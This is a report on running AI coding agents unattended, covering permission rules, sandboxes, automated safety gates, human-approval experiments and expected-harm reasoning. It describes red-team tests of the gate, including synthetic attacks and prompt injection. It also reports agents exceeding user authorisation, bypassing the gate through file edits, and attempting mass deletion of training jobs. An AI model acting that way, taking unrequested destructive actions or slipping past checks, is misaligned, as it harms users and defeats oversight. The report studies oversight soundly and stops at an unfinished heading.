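# Norms for deploying autonomous AI agents without human supervision

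## What it means to run an AI agent unattended

An AI agent is an AI model with tools for taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. An agent runs unattended when no person approves its actions beforehand or watches them as they happen. The clearest examples are in programming, where the two coding agents described below, Claude Code and Codex, have settings that let them work with nobody at the keyboard. Three kinds of people have a stake in the practice: the developer who builds the model or the agent, the deployer who puts the agent to work, and third parties, who never chose to use the agent but are affected by it.

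Definitions of "agent" vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines one as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. This is close to the older textbook definition of anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Neither definition requires much independence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, and one scale in it reserves the top level for systems that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. An agent far below that level can still run unattended, using tools to work on a task while no one is watching.

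### One cycle of an agent's work

The model inside an agent produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. Each cycle starts when the software sends the model the task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to use one of those tools, for instance to run a company's test suite. If the software permits the call, it runs the tests and adds their output to the record, which the model uses to propose its next call. If the software blocks the call, the model receives a refusal and may try another approach. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or something stops the run.

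A person can enter this loop at the point where the software permits or blocks an action. Anthropic documents how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, the software pauses before most actions that edit files, run system commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve that single action. Users who want fewer prompts can write rules. An allow rule lets a tool run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

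Anthropic points out that the software, not the model, enforces these rules, so they apply no matter what the model attempts. A plain-language instruction such as "don't push anything tonight" influences what the model attempts. Claude Code's automatic checks also treat such an instruction as a reason to block an action, but they reread it from the conversation each time, and it can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who wants a hard guarantee to use a deny rule.

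A sandbox is a technical boundary around what a command can reach once it is running. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files, while the approval policy sets when it must ask. A permission rule may allow the command that starts the tests, but it does not check what the test scripts do next, and one of them could delete a folder. In Claude Code, according to guidance from the University of Vermont, the operating system enforces the sandbox on every process that a command starts, so the boundary holds whatever the scripts contain. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which only the permission rules govern, so a careful deployer needs both permission rules and a sandbox.

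An automated gate is software, often an AI model, that allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's rules first, then allows most file reading and most edits inside the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier. Claude Code withholds the results of earlier tool calls from the classifier so that hostile text on a web page cannot steer it directly. In recent versions, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions, although Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower gate, in which a reviewer agent approves or denies eligible requests to cross the sandbox boundary without changing the limits inside it.

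When no user is present, Claude Code by default refuses any call that needs approval, unless the deployer has approved it in advance through a rule or a program. The deployer can instead start the run in auto mode, where the classifier decides, or choose a mode that switches off prompts and safety checks for all but a few actions. OpenAI offers a "never ask" policy for Codex, which a user can combine with a sandbox or with full access to the machine. An agent described as running unattended may therefore be limited to actions someone approved beforehand, or it may be able to do almost anything.

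Some safeguards also work differently when no user is present. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to prompting the user. An unattended run has no user to prompt, so the agent carries on working, though the blocked actions still do not run.

### Four kinds of supervision

"Supervised" can mean that a person approves an action before it runs, watches the work as it happens, reviews it afterwards, or has the power to stop it. An agent can easily have one of these kinds of supervision without another. For example, one Claude Code mode accepts file edits without asking, for users who would rather review all the changes together at the end. A manager might approve a payment but not watch it go through. Someone might follow the live log of a system that only a colleague can shut down.

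The power to stop an agent is the form of oversight people most often overrate. An off-switch is useful only when someone has a reason to press it, and that reason has to come from watching the agent or from an alarm. Feng and colleagues make a similar point when they call monitoring tools critical for knowing when to use the switch. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards works well for a draft, which the reviewer can throw away, but badly for a deleted record or a sent message.

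In this report, an agent is unattended when no one approves its actions or watches it run. Someone may still review its work later and be able to turn it off.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

Supervision describes what people do, while capability, authority and autonomy describe the agent. Public discussion tends to confuse these last three terms. Capability is what the agent can do successfully if nothing prevents it. Authority is what its tools, passwords and rules allow it to do. Autonomy is how far and for how long it acts without anyone's involvement.

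Feng and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can run in the background all day without supervision and still do very little, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user before each important step. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the same separation into a technical scheme, with levels that run from only observing, through proposing actions and acting after approval, to acting alone within set bounds and finally delegating to other agents. An agent may be allowed to take part in an action but not to carry it out alone.

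*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate the roles with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

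| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do | The example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help on demand | Control everything | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan or take over the agent's work | The agent reads reports; the user analyses the data |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice | Comment, request changes, pause | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
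| 4. Approver | The agent, which makes contact only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approve, refuse, supply passwords | The agent asks for a login and for a yes to its chosen format |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the logs or shut everything off | The agent delivers a finished report |

Only the user's role changes from row to row, so the example supports the paper's main claim that developers decide how autonomous an agent is, rather than autonomy arriving with a stronger model. The paper's proposed test for measuring autonomy fits that claim less well. A tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent passes. The least involvement that suffices sets the agent's level. Because this measures how much help the agent needs, a better model would raise the agent's level even if its design stayed the same.

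A low level on this scale does not prove that a human is supervising the agent, because Feng and colleagues count anyone who makes the initial request as a "user", including another AI agent. An agent that takes every step at the direction of a second agent therefore sits at level 1, even if no person has looked at either of them.

### The nightly code agent

Suppose a company starts a coding agent every evening. The agent works through a list of reported bugs, edits the code on a separate branch (a copy that does not affect the product), and runs the tests. It can read a copy of the customer records to reproduce bugs, and it can contact outside services to fetch software packages and documentation. In the morning, an engineer reads the finished work and decides what goes into the product.

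The agent runs unattended because nobody approves or watches its actions during the night, even if an automated gate checks each call. The people who could use its off-switch are asleep. The engineer reviews the code afterward, but the code does not show whether the agent sent a customer's address to an outside server at three in the morning. A log of network traffic could show this, but only after the address had been sent.

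The agent's capability is the share of the bugs it can fix. Its authority covers editing the branch, reading the records and making outside connections. Reading the records and making outside connections are more dangerous together than apart. On the five-level scale, the night's work is at level 5, but putting code into the product is at level 4 because that step waits for the engineer. One agent can therefore be at different levels for different actions, and a single number for the whole agent would hide this.

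The arrangement also depends on the company choosing the right settings. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending sensitive data to outside addresses and from merging changes that no human has approved. But according to Anthropic, it lets the agent push ordinary changes straight to the repository's main branch unless the repository has its own protection. Without that protection, the engineer who treats the morning reading as approval may be reading code that is already on the main branch.

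Now change one feature and leave the rest alone.

In this case, the company drops the morning review and lets changes into the product as soon as the tests pass. The agent is as capable as before and acts the same way during the night, but no person remains in the process, and each night's run builds on the previous night's mistakes. The step of letting changes into the product moves from level 4 to level 5, while the rating of the night's work stays the same.

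*Access to the live database.* The only change is that the agent can now edit the real customer records as well as read a copy. The engineer still reviews its work at 9 a.m., but now finds mistakes only after they have taken effect. A wrong change made at 2 a.m. has been affecting customers for seven hours by then, and a deletion may be permanent.

*Power to send email.* Again, only the agent's authority changes, but its actions now affect people outside the company, who cannot inspect the agent or switch it off. The agent's messages cannot be recalled once they are sent. If the agent also reads the replies, strangers can put text in front of the model, including text written to mislead it.

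### Why step-by-step approval is hard to keep

Agents can now take on long tasks, though how long depends heavily on who is measuring. METR, a nonprofit, rates tasks by the time a person needs for them. On its tests, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real research work inside the company and gives an estimated unaided success rate in October of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An engineer who has to answer a prompt at each step must stay at the desk for the whole run, which uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save, but an agent that fails more than half the time plainly needs some check.

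Developers and deployers are now settling that tension through default settings and daily habits, and their choices raise three questions. What would justify running an agent like the nightly one unattended? How do norms about doing so form? (A norm is a pattern that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to think that they should too.) If most practitioners come to run their agents this way, does that prove it is safe?

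## Does human approval of each step make an agent safer?

The obvious alternative to running an agent unattended is to have a person approve every action before it runs. The argument for this depends on four premises: the agent will sometimes propose something harmful, the permission prompt will show enough for a person to recognise the harm, the person will read it, and the person will then refuse. If any of the last three is false, the prompt only delays the harmful action by a second or two.

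Human oversight is effective if the person approving each action would notice a bad one and refuse it, and only nominal if they click without checking. A log of approvals doesn't show which is happening, because an engineer who reads two hundred safe commands and approves them all leaves the same record as one who approves them without reading. The surest test is to show approvers a bad command and count how many refuse it.

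### What older research on automation predicts

Psychologists studied this problem in factories long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at plants where machines ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer pay proper attention to a display on which very little happens. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would stay attentive, but people can copy down readings without taking them in.

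Bainbridge also argued that a plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors and decides faster than a person can, the person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. She called such checking "an impossible task". For rare faults she recommended automatic alarms, but pointed out that someone then has to notice when the alarm fails.

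Researchers now call the slackening of attention "automation complacency." In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to look for places where Bainbridge's problems persisted. A permission prompt avoids one of those problems because it halts the work until someone answers, so nobody can miss it by looking away. But it encourages habituation, in which people still see the prompt and, after hundreds of earlier ones, have learned to answer yes.

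Lawmakers have often assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He found that the policies don't examine this assumption, and that the evidence suggests it is wrong. One reason he has given, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. Government decisions are very different from the actions a developer approves in a terminal, but in both settings it is a mistake to count human approval as a safeguard without testing what the person catches.

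### The experiment with the swapped command

The largest test of permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends making an automated gate the default, and its main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

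The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's gate blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the gate blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. By subtraction, the gate and the testers both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
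| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company used both, so that a command ran only if the gate allowed it and a person approved it. On these figures the pair would have stopped 943 commands, which is 89.6%, against 89.0% for the gate alone. The remaining 110 would have passed both. In general, if the gate catches a share *g* of dangerous commands, and the person catches a share *h* of those that the gate misses, the combined catch rate is

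*g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*

Here *g* is 0.890 and *h* is 6 out of 116, or about 5%. The testers' overall rate of 13.6% does not affect the combined rate. If their refusals had been unrelated to the gate's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the gate let through, so the testers and the gate seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands. To raise the combined rate to 95%, the testers would have had to catch more than half of what the gate missed.

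Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's refusal rate stayed flat. This is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised the moment of the swap, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. The early figure matters more for policy, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter shifts or regular breaks would not have solved the problem.

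This result may not carry over fully to developers at work. The testers had less reason to read carefully than most developers do, because they had no code of their own to lose and no employer whose database might be deleted. But they also knew that someone was watching their performance, which usually makes people try harder. The lack of stakes seems likely to have had the larger effect, so 13.6% is probably too low for an engineer working on a system she knows, though the experiment can't establish by how much.

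The gate's 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the gate would have blocked in the same sessions, and a gate that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic had earlier put the rate of wrongful blocks at 0.4% on its real traffic, which is low, but that figure comes from different commands and an earlier version of the gate. Anthropic also does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones its engineers had used to develop the gate, the test was easier for the gate than for the testers.

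The overlap calculation has a weakness, which is that it assumes people would review actions the same way with a gate as without one. A company with a gate would probably show people only the few actions the gate flagged. Someone who sees three prompts a day may read them carefully, or may assume that approving them is a formality.

### Do clearer or rarer prompts help?

In an independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans who do not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions served the participants' tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching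 actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

That is far better than 13.6%, and there are several possible reasons. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The whole session took about eleven minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so refusing remained normal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long run of good ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these factors explains the better result.

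Thirty of the 34 participants in Yan's study allowed a milder action, a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested, and many of them may have been glad of it. Other approvals are harder to explain by preference. In a separate group, whose members first wrote their own standing rules, Yan could match 56 prompted actions to an earlier answer that the assistant should never do that kind of thing. Participants approved 24 of them anyway. People reported a strong sense of control under every design, including the one that let the most overreach through, so deployers cannot use that feeling to measure safety.

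A third group of 44 people received fewer prompts, to test whether this would make them more alert. A model approved eight of the actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% among people who had to answer all 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts by nearly half did not make people stricter, though this is a small test of the idea, since even 18 prompts are few compared with the hundreds in a working day.

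Fixing the wording of approval prompts is probably more promising. Coding agents usually show the command they want to run, but it is often hard to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what was at stake. One example is a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script whose contents the prompt does not show. Because the harmful part is missing from the prompt, approval fails at the second of the four premises, before the user's diligence matters.

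Developers' own accounts also suggest that diligence varies a good deal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that without blanket approval, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is an underestimate.

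Of the same respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, habitually approving trivial prompts would do little harm, because they would still pay attention to the serious ones. Anthropic's experiment is evidence against this, since most testers approved the swapped commands, which were clearly dangerous.

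*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives a further reason for doubt. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action.

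Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the link held when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was made up of volunteers, and the correlation cannot show that awareness makes people careless. Still, the result gives little support to companies that rely on training about the risks to make their staff review actions carefully.

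### Harm in real sessions

Experiments with fake commands do not show what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to find out by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, which measured the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. At that severity or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that ran behind the gate. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level tested.

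The comparison draws on real work with real consequences, which is a strength, but it is observational because users chose their own mode. Someone about to work on a live database may switch to manual approval because the job is risky. The manual group would then contain more dangerous work, making manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could also run the other way if people who prefer the gate use it for longer and more ambitious tasks.

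Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the rate of harm among all sessions, so the whole gap could come from how the pipeline selects sessions. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions are harmful in both modes, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 gated sessions, perhaps because a block by the gate attracts attention, the share is 2.4%. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the published figures do not rule it out.

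Still, the 6.3% is informative without any comparison, because it comes from sessions under human approval in which agents took serious actions that nobody had asked for. The oversight was nominal in each case, since either a person approved the harmful action or one of the user's own standing rules allowed it without a prompt.

### How good is the gate?

People are bad at approving commands, but that doesn't show that the software is good at it. Anthropic states that the gate matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and two outside firms contributed to that testing. As Anthropic presents them, the firms' results measure how well the gate resists attack and don't include a group of human reviewers, so the comparison with people is based on the tester experiment and the flagged sessions.

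Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past the gate. After Anthropic strengthened the gate, Apollo tested it again with attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-back attacks are a better guide than this total, which includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making its repairs. The improvement on the held-back set suggests that Anthropic did more than fix the specific failures it had been shown. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on normal traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

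Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automated reviewer.

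The zero is weaker evidence for the gate than it first appears, because attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with all prompts and checks switched off. That left the gate almost nothing to stop. The effect of an automated reviewer is clearer in OpenAI's product, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without one. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both companies' agents and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. It had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so it is unclear whether they were a fair test of OpenAI's product.

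The argument from expected harm covers how much a run of zero failures can prove. This run soon ended. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* states that on 26 August a security researcher reported successful attacks in small samples.

Researchers outside the company had reported a much worse result in the spring. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine system maintenance, such as clearing out old code branches, cancelling jobs or restarting services. Each request made the user's aim clear but left something important vague, such as which items the agent should touch or how risky the surroundings were. The researchers then checked 253 actions that changed something against a record of what the user had authorised. The gate missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded this authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).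 Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the count at 115 missed and 27 caught.

The gate failed partly because it did not check edits inside the working folder, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file, which bypassed the gate even though the agent was not trying to evade it. The classifier also made errors on the 160 actions it did examine, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones.

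Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% at the time, and Ji and colleagues say their figure does not contradict it because the workloads were so different. Anthropic's figure came from real actions in which an agent had overstepped. According to Machine Heart there were only 52 of these, so the rate amounts to about nine misses. The spring test also used an older model and an older gate than the August studies, and another Claude model produced its answer key, which humans then verified. Anthropic has since strengthened the gate, but the August results cannot show whether it would now pass, because the tester experiment used obviously dangerous commands, while in Ji and colleagues' scenarios the same command could be right or wrong depending on what the user meant.

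This difference affects how much human approval adds. The user knows whether they wanted one old branch deleted or all of them, while the classifier has to infer it. With the spring figures, the formula gives a *g* of only 0.19, which leaves plenty for a person to catch. A user who caught half of the remaining overreach would raise the combined rate to about 60%. That figure is only illustrative, because the spring test had no human reviewers. But it does show that the added value of 0.6 percentage points in Anthropic's experiment applies only to blatant dangers, where the gate is strongest.

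In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, and that the gate is better. But he points out that the gate still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and doubts that any version could stop an agent from running a malicious software package that looked like an ordinary part of the job. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misled the agent, a safeguard that works even if no person or machine spots the bad command.

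### Which human checks still make sense

The evidence is strongest against having one person approve a long stream of technical commands, one at a time, in the middle of other work. Anthropic's experiment measures roughly that practice. Critics can fairly call it a weak baseline, but it is how many developers work. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use. That figure proves little alone, because approving nearly all commands is correct if nearly all of them are safe, but it is worrying alongside the 13.6%.

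The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the job is, which the user knows better than any classifier. Rejecting it takes a minute. Developers' reasons for stepping in also tend to concern the job itself. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

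None of this shows that reviewing plans prevents harm. People may reject a plan because they dislike its style, and Anthropic did not give its testers a dangerous plan to see whether they would notice. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent decides to do later. Review depends on people engaging with what they are asked to approve. The 39% figure does show that they engage with plans, though they don't with command prompts.

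Some evidence also supports inspecting concrete changes. In the same survey, developers who looked at the exact lines an agent had altered were less likely to approve, without checking, four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This may be because careful people do both. Reviewing the record of what an agent did, rather than the code it produced, is less common. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit agents' actions.

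Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to a live production system. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but the advice could still be sound if someone who knows the system, and is asked only a few times a month, considers the decision instead of clicking through the prompt. That is plausible, and Yan's results with plainly worded actions support it a little, but the answers from developers on safety-critical systems are a reason not to assume it. A deployer who relies on such a review could test it as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally inserting a harmless fake and seeing whether the reviewer objects.

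For the company with the nightly code agent, hiring an engineer to approve each command overnight would not be a good use of money. By three in the morning she would be far past her fiftieth prompt, and if she performed like the testers, she would refuse about one dangerous command in twenty. She would be more useful in the evening, reading the agent's plan and asking why it needs real customer records at all, and in the morning, reading the network log along with the code. The company would still need the gate or a limit on the agent's access to stop a leak during the night.

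## Justifying unattended operation by expected harm

Hiring an engineer to approve the nightly agent's commands would probably cost more than it saved. That judgement is one case of a general argument for leaving agents alone:

1. Supervision has a cost.
2. It is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds that cost.
3. For some tasks, it prevents very little harm.
4. Those tasks may therefore run unattended.

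Supervision takes up an engineer's time, and work stops while the agent waits for an answer. Anthropic reports that among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes. The people who switched may already have been more productive, and more changes do not always mean more useful software, so the size of the loss from supervision is uncertain. For the argument, the loss only has to be greater than zero. Some companies already let agents work unattended. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished changes ready for review by morning.

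### Learned Hand's rule

Negligence law uses the idea that a precaution must be worth its burden. It requires reasonable care, meaning the level of precaution that the circumstances call for. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea algebraically in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge whose attendant had left it.

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, the bargee, went ashore at five in the afternoon and was still away at two the next afternoon, when men from a tug who were moving another barge failed to check its mooring lines properly. Six barges broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

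Hand reasoned that every vessel sometimes breaks from her moorings, so the owner's duty depends on the probability that she will (*P*), the loss if she does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

These quantities vary with the time and place. A storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, and the burden includes the attendant's loss of freedom, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. It did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

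As written, the rule compares the burden with the whole expected loss, which suits a precaution that would remove the risk entirely. A bargee would not have done that, and in practice the court counted only the harm he would have prevented. It made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking, because a bargee on board could have found the leak and called for help. It did not blame his absence for the breakaway or the collision, because Hand found that the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him.

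The same correction applies to a person who approves commands behind an automated gate. With *g* again as the gate's catch rate and *h* as the person's catch rate on what the gate misses, the person is worth having when

*B* < *P* × *L* × (1 − *g*) × *h*

### The nightly agent in dollars

Suppose one in 1,000 runs of the nightly code agent produces a command that would cost the company $50,000. With no check, the expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000, or $50 a run. The other rows below use the catch rates from Anthropic's tester experiment, and the last column repeats the calculation for a loss of $100 million.

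| Check | Harmful commands that get through | Expected loss per run if the harm costs $50,000 | If it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $50.00 | $100,000 |
| Person alone | 86.4% | $43.21 | $86,420 |
| Gate alone | 11.0% | $5.51 | $11,016 |
| Gate and person | 10.4% | $5.22 | $10,446 |

Adding a person to the gate saves about $0.28 a run in the smaller case and about $570 in the larger one. An engineer who costs $60 an hour would cost $480 for an eight-hour night, so hiring her would be worthwhile only if the possible loss were above roughly $84 million.

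Only the catch rates were measured, using paid testers who reviewed blatantly dangerous commands. The wage, the 1-in-1,000 chance and both losses are invented. The calculation also assumes that a run contains at most one harmful command, and it leaves out harm to the company's customers. Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block by the gate. If one block in a hundred prevented real damage, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 sessions, in line with the invented chance, but Anthropic does not give the actual share.

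One of Anthropic's own sessions suggests that the loss can be far larger than is typical. Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, but the gate stopped it. Anthropic chose this example to advertise the gate, so it shows what can happen but not how often such incidents occur.

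The catch rates matter as much as the invented numbers. On the vaguer requests in Ji and colleagues' spring test, the gate caught only 19% of unauthorised actions. If a person who knew the job caught half of the rest, she would save about $20 a run ($50 × 0.81 × 0.5). That would pay for twenty minutes of her time but nowhere near a whole night. A short evening review of the agent's plan could therefore be worth its cost even though all-night approval is not, but nobody has measured whether such a review would catch half.

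### A missing premise

The right-hand column of the table shows a gap in the argument. With $100 million at stake, hiring the engineer reduces the expected loss by $570 and costs $480, so hiring her is justified under Hand's rule. But the expected loss with both checks in place is still over $10,000 a night. Unless a night of bug fixing is worth more than that, the company should not run the agent on those terms, even with supervision.

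Supervision may prevent little harm because the task is nearly harmless, as when an agent drafts documentation that someone will read before anyone uses it. It may also prevent little harm because the supervisor is bad at noticing danger, which was the main reason the testers added so little. Only the first reason supports running the agent unattended. If the supervisor is ineffective, the danger remains and the company needs some other protection.

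The argument from expected harm also needs the premise that the residual risk (the chance and size of harm left after all safeguards have acted) is acceptable given what the run achieves, and that no easier precaution would reduce it. Advocates of unattended operation often compare the automated check only with an inattentive human reviewer, but a fairer comparison would also include the same agent with less access.

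### When an average is a poor guide

Even with that premise added, the argument treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a larger chance of a moderate one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, illustrates the problem with two coin bets. In the first, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. In the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost anyone would see them as very different.

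An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss has an expected loss of $50 a run, and so does one with a 1-in-2,000,000 chance of causing a $100 million loss. A firm worth $20 million would survive the smaller loss but go bankrupt from the larger. One standard defence of using expected loss is that losses average out over many runs, but a bankrupt firm can't keep operating long enough for that to happen. A defender can reply that *L* should have included the cost of bankruptcy. That reply is sound as far as it goes, and it implies that the correct *L* for an irreversible loss is often much higher than the repair bill. Irreversible harm also deprives the company of a chance to learn. The company can restore a deleted table and change the agent's rules before the next run, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's address, whatever it learns.

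Another difficulty is that nobody knows the true chance of a harmful command on a given night. This uncertainty hardly affects whether to hire the engineer to prevent a $50,000 loss, because she would save only $2.85 a run even if the chance were 1 in 100. But the decision does depend on the chance when the loss is $100 million, because she would save about $6 a run if it were 1 in 100,000 and about $5,700 if it were 1 in 100.

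A company that is unsure how likely harm is should average its estimates when calculating expected loss. If it thinks that 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 200. Nearly all of that comes from the pessimistic estimate, even if the company has no special aversion to uncertainty. Some people also avoid bets with unknown odds when the average looks good, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call ambiguity aversion. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational.

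### Many copies of one model

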